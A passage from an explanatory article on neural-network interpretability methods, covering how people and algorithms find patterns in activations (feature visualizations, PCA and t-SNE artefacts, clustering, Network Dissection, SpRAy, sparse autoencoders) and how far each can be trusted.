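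Avrahamy and colleagues tried this on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in Gemma-2-2B-it, a small model from Google. Their descriptions won direct comparisons two to three times as often as descriptions based on the neuron's top-activating inputs, and the vectors accounted for more of the neuron's range of activations than sparse autoencoder features did. The test somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers chose layers where the weights line up well with the vocabulary. The language model also saw top-activating examples for each vector, so part of the gain may come from splitting the neuron into parts before reading any examples. That would fit the BERT results, since one part of a neuron is likely to dominate a single list for the whole neuron.

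### Patterns spread over many units

Some patterns are almost invisible in any single unit, however many examples one reads. Suppose a property raises the average activation of each of 1,000 neurons by 0.1, while each neuron varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. If half the tokens have the property, the best cut-off on the sum of $m$ of these neurons classifies a share

$$\Phi(0.05\sqrt{m})$$

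of the tokens correctly, where $\Phi(x)$ is the part of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. For one neuron this is 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. For two it is 53 per cent, so in a scatter plot of any two neurons the two groups would look like a single cloud. For all 1,000 it is 94 per cent.

PCA would find the right direction in this example if there were enough tokens, because the variance along it is 3.5, compared with 1 in every direction at right angles to it. But activations in a real model also vary with the topic, the position in the text and other factors. If two of these factors each produce a variance above 3.5, they take up the first two axes and the plot no longer shows the property. A probe trained on labelled tokens would still find the property, but someone has to suspect that it exists before they can label the tokens.

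People also recognise some patterns, such as quotation marks and brackets, more readily than others. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ask whether image classifiers might be sensitive to features that people can't perceive at all. One reason to think so is adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that still change the network's answer. Borowski and colleagues also cite work from 2018 suggesting that easily understood units are less important to a network than others. If so, people who read units by eye would be drawn to the less important ones. It is hard to say how many patterns people miss this way, because they don't count the ones they fail to recognise.

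### How well people predict a unit's response

A person may have a good sense of what a unit responds to without being able to describe it. To test for this, Borowski and colleagues had people predict the responses of units in InceptionV1. Each unit was a channel, a set of neurons that respond to the same feature at different positions in an image, and its activation was the average over all positions. Participants saw reference images that activated the channel strongly, in most cases next to images that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

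Participants chose correctly 92 per cent of the time when the reference images were photographs and 82 per cent when they were feature visualizations. With no reference images, they were close to chance. A feature visualization is an artificial image like those in an activation atlas, except that the program adjusts the pixels to make one unit's activation as high as possible. Participants were more accurate and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs, even though many researchers had expected feature visualizations to isolate exactly what a unit responds to. People who had worked with this kind of network did no better than people who hadn't. Participants were only slightly more accurate on channels that researchers had picked out as especially easy to interpret than on random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

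This was the easiest version of the task, because one photograph came from the top of the channel's range and the other from the bottom. A 2023 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues used the same task on a larger scale, with 767 randomly chosen units from nine vision networks and more than 1,900 crowd workers. In the easy version, people scored about 80 per cent with photographs on all nine networks. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were slightly harder.

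Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for two of the networks. Instead of the photographs that activated a unit most, they used new ones from around the 99th percentile, which still activated it more strongly than almost all others. Scores fell sharply, and with feature visualizations they fell almost to chance. Some units that people understood well in the easy version became hard to predict, while others remained more predictable, so a unit's score on the easy version is a poor guide to how well people can predict the rest of its behaviour.

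The harder photographs could belong to a separate kind of behaviour that the reference images were never meant to illustrate. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations has a single hump that tapers off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. This makes a separate behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two unrelated triggers with overlapping activations can also produce a single hump. In either case, a person who has studied the top examples doesn't know much about what the unit does on most of its inputs.

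We may also know which photographs a unit responds to without knowing what in them it responds to. Dog eyes nearly always appear in dog faces, so we may not be able to tell from photographs alone which of the two matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph and covered part of each with a plain square, placed where it reduced the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly.

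Chance was again 50 per cent. People who saw no reference images scored 60 per cent, perhaps because it often matters whether the main object in a photograph is covered. Reference images of any kind raised the score only to about 67 per cent. Feature visualizations helped no more than photographs, whether whole or blurred everywhere except the most important patch. More than 300 crowd workers took part, so a few inattentive people are unlikely to explain the small gain. All three experiments used image classifiers, and people may be better or worse at predicting neurons in language models.

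### Pictures that mislead about a unit

Feature visualizations can mislead people as well as leave them uncertain. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose feature visualizations are completely wrong. In one, they added a small classifier that detects whether the input is a photograph or an artificial image. A new unit copies the activation of an existing feather unit when the input is a photograph, and of a doughnut unit when it is artificial. The new unit's feature visualization is therefore a doughnut, although in photographs the unit responds only to feathers. When they did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a second method that needs no classifier, they gave all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly the same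 visualization, with no loss of accuracy.

Ordinary networks don't contain such a circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. They took the feature visualization for a class, such as cats, and compared the activations it produced in each layer with those from photographs of cats. As a baseline, they compared photographs from different classes. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualization was about as similar to photographs of its own class as photographs from different classes were to each other. The similarity rose only in the last third. The visualization eventually produced a high activation for its class, but largely through different units from those that photographs of the class activate. The study tested only visualizations for the last layer of one network, made with one method, though that method was the standard one.

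There is also a more general problem with looking at extremes. Suppose someone knows only a unit's highest and lowest activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, and the two images that produce them. If they guess the midpoint for every other image, they will be wrong by at most

$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

Geirhos and colleagues proved that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because for any unit there could be another with the same extremes and very different activations in between. This proof concerns the worst case, and people can often do better, at least for images near the extremes, as they did when they scored 82 per cent in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore but not to confirm, and always alongside real examples.

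### Groups that t-SNE and UMAP create

Scatter plots made with t-SNE or UMAP can also mislead because of how these methods treat distance. Before t-SNE computes its weights $p_{ij}$, it chooses a separate length scale for each row so that every row has about the same effective number of neighbours, a number the user sets and which is called the perplexity. The length scale is short in a dense group and long in a loose one. If neighbours are 1 unit apart in one group and 10 units apart in another, the two groups can end up about equally large on the plot, so a reader can't tell that one is ten times as spread out.

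UMAP makes a similar adjustment. The weight of the link from row $i$ to a neighbouring row $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, $\rho_i$ is the distance from row $i$ to its nearest neighbour and $\sigma_i$ is a length scale that UMAP sets for each row. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, whether it is 1 unit away or 100. A token unlike any other can therefore land inside a group as if it belonged there.

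The gaps between groups are even less reliable, because both methods treat two distant rows almost the same whether they are 20 units apart or 200. Where such groups end up depends heavily on where the dots started and how they repelled one another, so two groups that are side by side in one run may be far apart in the next.

Both methods can also produce groups from pure noise. Suppose each token's activations were 4,096 independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between two tokens would be about 90.5, with a standard deviation of only 1, so all tokens would be nearly the same distance apart and chance would decide which ones are neighbours. If the user sets a small number of neighbours, the methods pull these accidental neighbours together and the plot can break up into clumps. The plot can also show gaps in a continuous line of tokens where tokens are rare.

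It helps to run the method several times with different settings and starting positions. A group that appears only once is probably an artefact, but one that appears every time may still come from accidental neighbours, since these are the same in every run. It is therefore worth checking in the full activations whether tokens in a group are closer to one another than to other tokens, and comparing the plot with plots of data that contain no groups.

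### Waves and arcs from PCA

PCA doesn't distort distances in this way, but it can produce elegant curves from data that contain nothing of the kind. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that moves at random in a space of many dimensions. Each step is independent of the ones before:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t,$$

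where $\xi_t$ is random with an average of zero. One might expect PCA to show a shapeless tangle with the variance spread over many axes. But for a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the share of the variance on axis $k$ is

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

The first axis accounts for 61 per cent of the variance and the second for 15 per cent. The position on axis $k$ after $t$ of $n$ steps is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$, so it traces half a wave on the first axis, a full wave on the second, one and a half waves on the third, and so on.

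It is easy to work out what a plot of the first two axes looks like. Writing $\theta = \pi t/n$, and ignoring the scale of the axes, the point is at $x=\cos\theta$ and $y=\cos 2\theta$. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$,

$$y = 2x^2 - 1,$$

which is a smooth arc. Other pairs of axes give loops and figures of eight known as Lissajous curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and got almost exactly these shapes. They were interested in plots of how a network's weights change during training, which often contain such curves. When they analysed the training of two image classifiers, the variances resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift.

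Random walks are one case of a broader problem. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Shinn's work on "phantom oscillations" in recordings of brain activity. PCA tends to return waves when measurements change smoothly over time or space, or when the same signal occurs with small shifts, even if nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording also show how PCA misses structure, using three sets of points that have the same principal axes: a single round cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur.

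The same thing can happen when a researcher averages activations along an ordered scale, such as position in a text, the year or the size of a number. Neighbouring averages are usually similar, so PCA tends to show an arc or a wave. By the formula above, the first six axes of a long random walk capture 91 per cent of the variance, not much less than the 95 per cent that Gurnee and colleagues found for character counts. The small number of axes and the curve would therefore be weak evidence without their experiment on line breaks.

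Phantom waves have a recognisable form, so researchers can sometimes rule them out. Each axis has its own frequency, and the lowest frequencies have the most variance. The five frequencies in the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found are all 14 or higher, whereas smooth data would mostly produce the lowest ones. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) makes a similar argument about a network trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei. A plot of the network's vectors for the number of protons has a periodic pattern and separates even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness can't explain that split, because neighbouring numbers fall on opposite sides. But this kind of check rules out only one kind of artefact, and it works only when the real pattern looks different from the phantom one.

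### False discoveries from exploring charts

A person who looks at enough plots will see patterns that are not real, even if every plot is accurate. Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured how often this happens in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*. They asked people to explore artificial data sets with charts and report what they found, then checked the reports against the relationships they knew to be real. More than 60 per cent of the reported insights were false.

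Even careful viewers can report mostly false patterns when real ones are rare. Suppose 10 out of 100 plots contain a real pattern and a viewer recognises 8 of them. Suppose the viewer also sees a pattern in 14 per cent of the other 90, the rate at which annotators saw patterns in random sentences in the BERT experiment. The viewer would then report about 21 patterns, of which about 13, or 61 per cent, would be false. If only 2 of the 100 plots contained a real pattern, about 90 per cent of the reported patterns would be false at the same rates. The share of false discoveries depends as much on how rare real patterns are as on the viewer's judgement, and nobody knows how rare they are in a large network.

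The 60 per cent figure won't carry over directly to people who study neural networks, because it comes from general charts and a very open task. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Odds and insights* that participants had to report "any reliable observations", and that only about 20 per cent of answers were wrong in another experiment where people had specific questions to answer. Scrolling through neurons in the hope of finding something interesting is closer to the first task, while checking whether a certain neuron responds to line breaks is closer to the second.

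Sarma and colleagues found in an experiment that people made fewer false discoveries when charts showed how uncertain the values were. Zgraggen and colleagues found that a statistical correction for every comparison a person made, including those that led to nothing, worked about as well as checking the insights on fresh data. But people who browse plots of activations rarely record the ones they glanced at and dismissed, so checking on fresh data is usually more practical.

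Researchers who rely on plots can reply that looking is meant to suggest hypotheses, and that confirming them is a separate job. The statistician John Tukey, who championed exploring data by eye, agreed. *The garden of forking paths in visualization* (Pu and Kay, 2018) recounts that he called it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmatory. In the work on modular addition, for example, Nanda and colleagues used the periodic plots only as a starting point for their tests. If the waves had been an artefact, the researchers would have lost some time but would not have published a false result.

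This reply is a good defence of looking by eye, as long as the proposed patterns are then tested on different data. A description based on a neuron's top 16 examples will fit those examples, so they can't be used to test it. For the BERT neurons, checking a second data set was often enough to expose the mistake, and would have taken only a few more minutes per neuron. The reply is much weaker as an answer to what people miss, because testing can't find a pattern that nobody proposed.

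## How do clustering and other search algorithms find groups in activations?

An algorithm can search every unit in a network and return candidate patterns that no person had thought to look for. Many such algorithms need neither a trained dictionary nor a language model. Some start from a list of named concepts and look for units that match them. Others look for groups in the activations without using named concepts, and a person then works out what the members of each group have in common.

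### Matching units to a list of concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared every unit in a layer of an image classifier with 1,197 visual concepts, using images with labels such as "dog", "leg" or "black" for individual pixels. A unit here is a channel, which has an activation at each position in the image, so its activations form a map.

For each unit, Bau and colleagues chose a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across the whole collection. They enlarged the unit's map to the size of the image and kept the area above the threshold. For each concept, they then computed the intersection over union (IoU), which is

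$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels above the threshold and labelled with the concept}}{\text{pixels above the threshold, labelled with the concept, or both}}.$$

Suppose the collection has a million pixels, so that 5,000 are above a unit's threshold. Dogs cover 8,000 pixels, and 3,000 of these are above the threshold. The union is 5,000 + 8,000 − 3,000 = 10,000 pixels, so the IoU is 3,000/10,000, or 0.30. If cats cover 6,000 pixels and 500 of them are above the threshold, the IoU for cats is 500/10,500, or 0.048. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for any concept with an IoU above 0.04, so this unit detects both dogs and cats. But they label it only with the best match, "dog", which omits its response to cats.

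Real scores are often lower than in this example. Bau and colleagues report an IoU of 0.216 for a dog unit and 0.293 for a train unit in the classifier ResNet-152. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best units Bau and colleagues show reach only about 0.3, and that the cut-off of 0.04 is surprisingly low. Two areas of equal size with an IoU of 0.04 share only about 8 per cent of their pixels.

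The fixed threshold partly explains the low scores. If sky covers 10 per cent of all pixels, a unit that responds only to sky can exceed the threshold on at most a twentieth of those pixels, for an IoU of 0.05. A low score can therefore mean a poor match, or just a concept much larger or smaller than the area above the threshold. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so the method is safer for comparing networks than for describing a single unit.

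They also asked people to judge the labels for a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that was trained to recognise scenes. Among units whose meaning people agreed on, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37 per cent in the first. For labels written by people, the figures were 91 and 82 per cent. Early layers respond to simple shapes and textures, and the list had few good names for these.

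*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) points out that looking only at activations above a high threshold, like looking only at top-activating examples, gives a partial view of what a neuron recognises. It proposes dividing a neuron's activations into several ranges and searching for a separate description of each. The descriptions are logical formulas, such as "dog or cat, but not sofa", so they can also cover a neuron with two triggers.

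Bau and colleagues used their scores to test whether single units match more concepts than random mixtures of units do. They replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that loses no information. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, reports that rotation also greatly reduced this number in a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of objects.

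In BERT, by contrast, annotators found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons. This is compatible with the AlexNet result because the networks were very different, and so were the tests. The annotators could write down any pattern they noticed among a few sentences, while a mixture of AlexNet units had to match a concept from a fixed list, pixel by pixel, across a whole collection of images.

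### Clustering inputs

Without a list of concepts, an algorithm can look for inputs that produce similar activations across a whole layer. This groups the rows of the table of activations. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) does this for image classifiers.

Researchers first record a layer's activations for a set of images. They reduce each unit's activation map to one or two numbers, such as its average or maximum, so that a dog on the left of a photograph counts as similar to a dog on the right. They then divide each unit's numbers by the largest absolute value the unit reaches on any image.

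This scaling can change which images are neighbours. Suppose one unit has a maximum activation of 10 and another has a maximum of 1, and three images have the activations (2, 0.1), (2.5, 0.9) and (4, 0.1). Before scaling, the first image is 0.94 from the second and 2 from the third. After scaling, those distances are 0.80 and 0.2. Bäuerle and colleagues scale the units because nobody knows in advance how much weight later layers give to each, but this also makes a unit that barely matters to the network count as much as one that matters a lot.

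The last step uses a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN to find groups of images that are packed more densely than their surroundings, leaving out isolated images. The user only needs to set the minimum group size, which was five images here, not the number of groups. Bäuerle and colleagues chose the smallest groups available from the algorithm rather than its default, because large groups were hard to interpret.

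The groups depend a lot on how the user reduces the maps. In an early layer of the classifier Inception V3, using the averages produced three groups of images with an artificial white background. Using the averages and standard deviations together put most of these images into one group. Using the maxima also produced one group, but it included ordinary photographs with bright areas, because a single bright patch is enough for a high maximum. Bäuerle and colleagues found few groups when they did not reduce the maps.

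The groups also depend on which images are used. More images generally produced more and finer groups. In a small classifier, a group of night scenes appeared with the training images but not with the test images, even though both sets had the same balance of classes. A missing group is therefore weak evidence that the network does not represent something.

In a late layer of another classifier, they found a group of photographs of people holding fish. They checked the training images for tench, a freshwater fish, and almost all showed a person holding one. The network may have learned to recognise the person or the pose instead of the fish. The group alone isn't enough to establish this, because photographs of people holding fish look alike and would probably end up together in any network that represents people. Testing the classifier on photographs of tench under water would be a better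 check.

### Grouping neurons

An algorithm can also group the table's columns to find neurons that respond to the same thing. NeuroCartography, which Bäuerle and colleagues compare with their own method, groups neurons in an image classifier by where in the image they are active. Shilov and colleagues grouped a language model's neurons by their joint influence on its predictions.

NeuroCartography starts by listing the 200 images, out of 1.2 million, that activate each neuron most. The similarity of two neurons is the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one, the same ratio as IoU. Neurons for cars and neurons for roads may be grouped together at this stage because cars and roads appear in the same photographs. The system then compares the neurons' activation maps on a sample of the images, which separates neurons that are active in different parts of an image.

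Comparing every pair of neurons would take too long, so NeuroCartography uses random hash functions, which are likely to give similar lists the same code. It computes many codes for each neuron and puts two neurons together if any one of their codes matches. With $b$ codes of $r$ values each, two neurons with similarity $s$ have a probability of

$$1-(1-s^r)^b$$

of ending up together. For the lists of images, the system uses 2,000 codes of 3 values. Two neurons with 36 of their 200 images in common have a similarity of about 0.1 and an 86 per cent chance of ending up together. With codes of 5 values, the chance would be only 2 per cent. The user never sets the number of groups directly, but the length of the codes largely determines it.

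NeuroCartography found a set of neurons that respond to watermarks, the faint text that picture agencies print across photographs. Watermarks can appear on pictures of almost anything, so these neurons are often active together but not with neurons for any particular object. NeuroCartography can't split a polysemantic neuron, so one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars goes into a group as a whole.

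### Neighbour graphs and topology

Both kinds of grouping depend on a measure of distance or similarity. Straight-line distance can be misleading if the activations lie on a curve, like the one for character counts. A common solution is to build a nearest-neighbour graph, which links each input to its $k$ closest neighbours, and to measure the distance between two inputs as the length of the shortest path along the links.

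Suppose 31 inputs lie 10 degrees apart along an arc that covers 300 degrees of a circle of radius 1. The straight-line distance between the two ends is 1. With $k=2$, the route between them through the graph follows the arc and is about 5.2 long. With $k=7$, the two ends are among each other's nearest neighbours, so the graph links them directly and the route is only 1 long. If $k$ is too small for unevenly spaced data, the graph can break into pieces with no route between them.

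*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) offers this as one of several distances for persistent homology, a method from topology, the mathematics of shape and connectedness. The method links all inputs that are less than a distance $\varepsilon$ apart, increases $\varepsilon$ from zero, and records the value at which each group merges with another, so no single scale has to be chosen at the start. A group that stays separate over a wide range of $\varepsilon$ is called persistent and is less likely to be noise. Topology can also detect loops and branches, as in TopoAct, but *HOLE* tracks only how groups merge.

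For example, six inputs might lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 15. When $\varepsilon$ is between 1 and 4, there are three groups: 0 to 2, 6 and 7, and 15 alone. The first two merge at 4, leaving two groups until everything merges at 8. Two groups therefore persist over a slightly wider range of $\varepsilon$ than three. If we add an input at 4, the first two groups merge at 2 because the new input bridges the gap. Small shifts in the activations change the merging distances only slightly, but a few inputs in a gap can join groups that are otherwise far apart. Athreya and Rosen note that these merges are essentially the same as those of single-linkage clustering, a much older method.

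Athreya and Rosen use cosine distance by default, which compares only the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths. The vectors (1, 1) and (4, 4) are far apart in straight-line distance, but their cosine distance is 0. Athreya and Rosen argue that direction carries most of the meaning in a network's activations, and that straight-line distances become almost equal when there are many units. The second argument is weak, because cosine distances also become almost equal. For random activations of 4,096 units, they would all be close to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.016.

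Someone still has to choose a scale at which to look at the groups. Athreya and Rosen do this with the images' known classes, by maximising

$$Q = 0.7P + 0.3H,$$

where $P$ is the share of images whose class is the most common in their group, and $H$ is the share that would be left if one kept only the largest part of each class that falls in a single group. For 200 images from ten equal classes, putting every image in its own group gives $P=1$ and $H=0.05$, so $Q$ is 0.715. A useful grouping should therefore score well above 0.7. This way of choosing also favours groups that match classes people already know. For open-ended exploration, users can set the scale by hand.

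Athreya and Rosen applied the method to a transformer that classifies small images into ten classes with 96 per cent accuracy. In layer 9 the classes quickly merged into one group as $\varepsilon$ grew, while in layer 11 they stayed separate for longer. A researcher can use this to find the depth at which the classes separate, but only with the class labels.

### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

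Similar activations don't always have similar effects on the output, so Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues clustered relevance maps instead in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). A relevance map scores each pixel by its contribution to a particular answer.

To compute a relevance map for a neural network, they start with the score for one class and pass it backwards through the layers. If input $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, it receives the share

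$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

of the relevance $R_j$ of the neurons it feeds into. A neuron with a relevance of 6 whose two inputs contributed 3 and 1 passes 4.5 to the first and 1.5 to the second. The pixels' scores add up to the original score for the class. A relevance map is thus not a record of raw activations. It also depends on the weights and the chosen answer, so one photograph has different maps for "horse" and "person".

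Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) shrinks relevance maps to a common size and links similar ones in a graph. It computes the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph. If the graph consisted of exactly four separate pieces, four eigenvalues would be zero, so a large jump after the fourth smallest suggests four groups. Real data may produce several jumps, and the user decides which are meaningful.

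Lapuschkin and colleagues studied two classifiers on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises local patches of an image. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses. But the researchers noticed from individual relevance maps that the Fisher vector classifier often relied on a copyright tag in the lower left corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. Removing the tag made the classifier miss the horse, and adding it to a photograph of a sports car changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

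So people had found the tag by eye before SpRAy grouped the maps. SpRAy found it again without using their finding, and sorted the classifier's evidence for horses into four groups: a horse and rider, the tag in upright photographs, the tag in wide photographs, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

SpRAy's new discovery was about the neural network. The researchers had looked through relevance maps for all 20 classes and noticed nothing wrong with "aeroplane", but SpRAy showed a separate group of aeroplane photographs with high relevance along the edges. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had filled the missing space by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced smooth blue strips, which the network had learned to use. Filling the space differently strongly affected the network's answers. This is good evidence that clustering can find what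 careful readers miss, though it is a single case and the researchers do not say how many maps they had read by hand.

### Neurons compared with principal components

An algorithm can also return a short list of directions instead of groups. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares the neurons of AlexNet with its principal components, the axes that PCA finds. The paper defines completeness as how accurately an explanation reflects what the network does, and measures it in two ways.

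In the first of AlexNet's fully connected layers, 42 principal components account for 80 per cent of the variance in the activations, while 2,782 neurons are needed to account for as much. The size of this gap means that the neurons' activations are highly correlated. PCA was bound to need fewer directions, because no other set of 42 directions can capture more variance.

Dey and colleagues then removed components or neurons, starting with those of highest variance, and measured how accurately the network still classified images. In most layers, accuracy fell faster when they removed components. This shows that the leading components matter for classification, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because removing a component also removed more variance than removing a neuron would.

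In a user study, 22 people saw rows of images that ran from one end of a component's or neuron's range to the other. Each row appeared next to a shuffled version, and participants had to pick the one with a coherent progression. On average, they did better with components than with neurons in every layer, most clearly in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers. Participants had to see an order in the images but did not have to name what was changing, and a component could show a clear progression while mixing several concepts.

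The results are consistent with Bau and colleagues' finding that random mixtures of AlexNet's units matched far fewer concepts than the units themselves. Principal components are also mixtures of units, but they are based on the correlations between units rather than chosen at random. Some mixtures can be easier to interpret than a single neuron, even if most are harder.

PCA may not be the best way to pick directions. An earlier paper, *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), tested several methods on an artificial layer of stripe detectors that differed in only three known properties: the spacing, angle and phase of the stripes. PCA recovered the spacing and phase but missed the angle. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions that need not be at right angles, recovered all three. Two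 other standard methods recovered none.

### Naming a group and deciding whether it matters

Dey and colleagues had to look at pictures to decide whether a direction represented the angle or the spacing of stripes. This took about two minutes per direction. They warn of confirmation bias, because people are more likely to notice a change they already expect. They knew the right answers for the artificial layer, but had no clear expectations to check against for the later layers of a real network.

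People often agree on a name for a group of images. When Bäuerle and colleagues showed such groups to eight machine-learning practitioners, most chose similar titles, such as "winged animals" or "yellow butterfly". Agreement doesn't make a name right, because people can accept one that is too broad. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), which extends the search for matching concepts beyond a fixed list, had 100 people rate its descriptions. Some neurons labelled "bird" got high ratings for precision even though most of their images suggested a head or a wing specifically.

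Even a list of concepts doesn't fully settle what to call a unit. Bau and colleagues show a unit that people had labelled "windows" and their algorithm labelled "chequered". Both labels fit the images, and to tell which is right, someone would have to test the unit on windows without a grid, or grids that aren't windows.

A match or a group also does not show whether the network relies on it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* makes this criticism of Network Dissection, which does not test the effect of removing a unit. For the horse classifier, people had to think of cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a car. They also had to recognise that two of SpRAy's four groups were about the same tag, and to judge which groups were a problem, because SpRAy could not distinguish reasonable, if imperfect, evidence of a horse, such as a rider or a hurdle, from a copyright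 tag.

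## How do sparse autoencoders find patterns, and how far can they be trusted?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network trained on the activations of the network being studied. Researchers designed SAEs for the case where a network stores more features than it has units, as the superposition hypothesis holds, and nobody knows all the features in advance. PCA can't find all the features in that case because it returns at most as many directions as a layer has units, and Network Dissection can't because it finds only concepts that someone has put on a list.

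### How the method works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers $f$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction of length 1, and the columns together form the dictionary. The number $f_i$ is the activation of SAE feature $i$. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation, adds up the results and adds a constant vector $b_d$.

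Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the average of this loss as low as possible over many recorded activations:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which favours explanations with few active features. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the directions to match, without activating fewer features. The loss doesn't measure what the text means or how the network later uses the activation.

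To see how this separates overlapping directions, suppose a layer has two units. Property A adds to the activation along (1, 0), and property B adds to it along (0.6, 0.8), about 53 degrees away. The first unit responds to both properties, so it is polysemantic. Projecting onto A's direction doesn't solve the problem, because a token with only B at strength 2 would seem to have A at strength 1.2. But an encoder can have different weights from the decoder and cancel the overlap:

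$$f_A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.75\,x_2), \qquad f_B = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.25\,x_2).$$

The table compares this dictionary with a trivial one whose two directions are just the two units.

| Token | Activation (trivial dictionary) | Sum | $f_A$ and $f_B$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at strength 2 | 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 and 0 | 2 |
| B at strength 2 | 1.2 and 1.6 | 2.8 | 0 and 2 | 2 |
| A at 2, B at 1 | 2.6 and 0.8 | 3.4 | 2 and 1 | 3 |

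Both dictionaries rebuild all three activations perfectly, so their reconstruction error is the same. The sparsity penalty favors the second dictionary, because its sum is 7, compared with 8.2 for the trivial one. When there are more features than units, no encoder can cancel every overlap, so the method depends on few features being active at once, as with the three arrows in a plane in the first section.

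The penalty also makes activations slightly too low. If the correct activation of a single feature is $a$, the loss is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ highest activations for each token.

The penalty has a more serious side effect, which appears if we add a third direction, pointing straight at (2.6, 0.8), to the example. The last token then needs only one feature, with an activation of 2.72, instead of two whose activations add up to 3. The penalty therefore favours a separate entry for "A and B together", even though the network just added A and B.

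### What the researcher sets and what comes out

The researcher chooses a layer, a collection of text, the size of the dictionary and the sparsity, which is set by either $\lambda$ or $k$. Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and looked most closely at one with 4,096 entries.

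A trained SAE provides a direction for each feature and a short list of active features for each token. The features have no names, so a person or a language model still has to read examples and describe them. Some features are useless. Of the 4,096 features, 168 were never active on 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on less than one in a million, even though the researchers had repeatedly reset inactive features during training and pointed them at activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

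Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working, but found none satisfactory. One useful check is to replace the model's activations with the rebuilt ones and measure how much its predictions worsen. With the 4,096-entry dictionary, the damage was 21 per cent of that from setting all the neurons to zero. With 131,072 entries and a weaker penalty, it was 5.5 per cent. The remaining damage comes from activity that the dictionary doesn't capture, which may include many rare features.

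### SAE features compared with neurons

One of the 4,096 features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this feature is active. Arabic's share of these tokens rises from 25 per cent where the feature is barely active to 98 per cent where its activation is above 5. When the researchers ablated the feature, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse.

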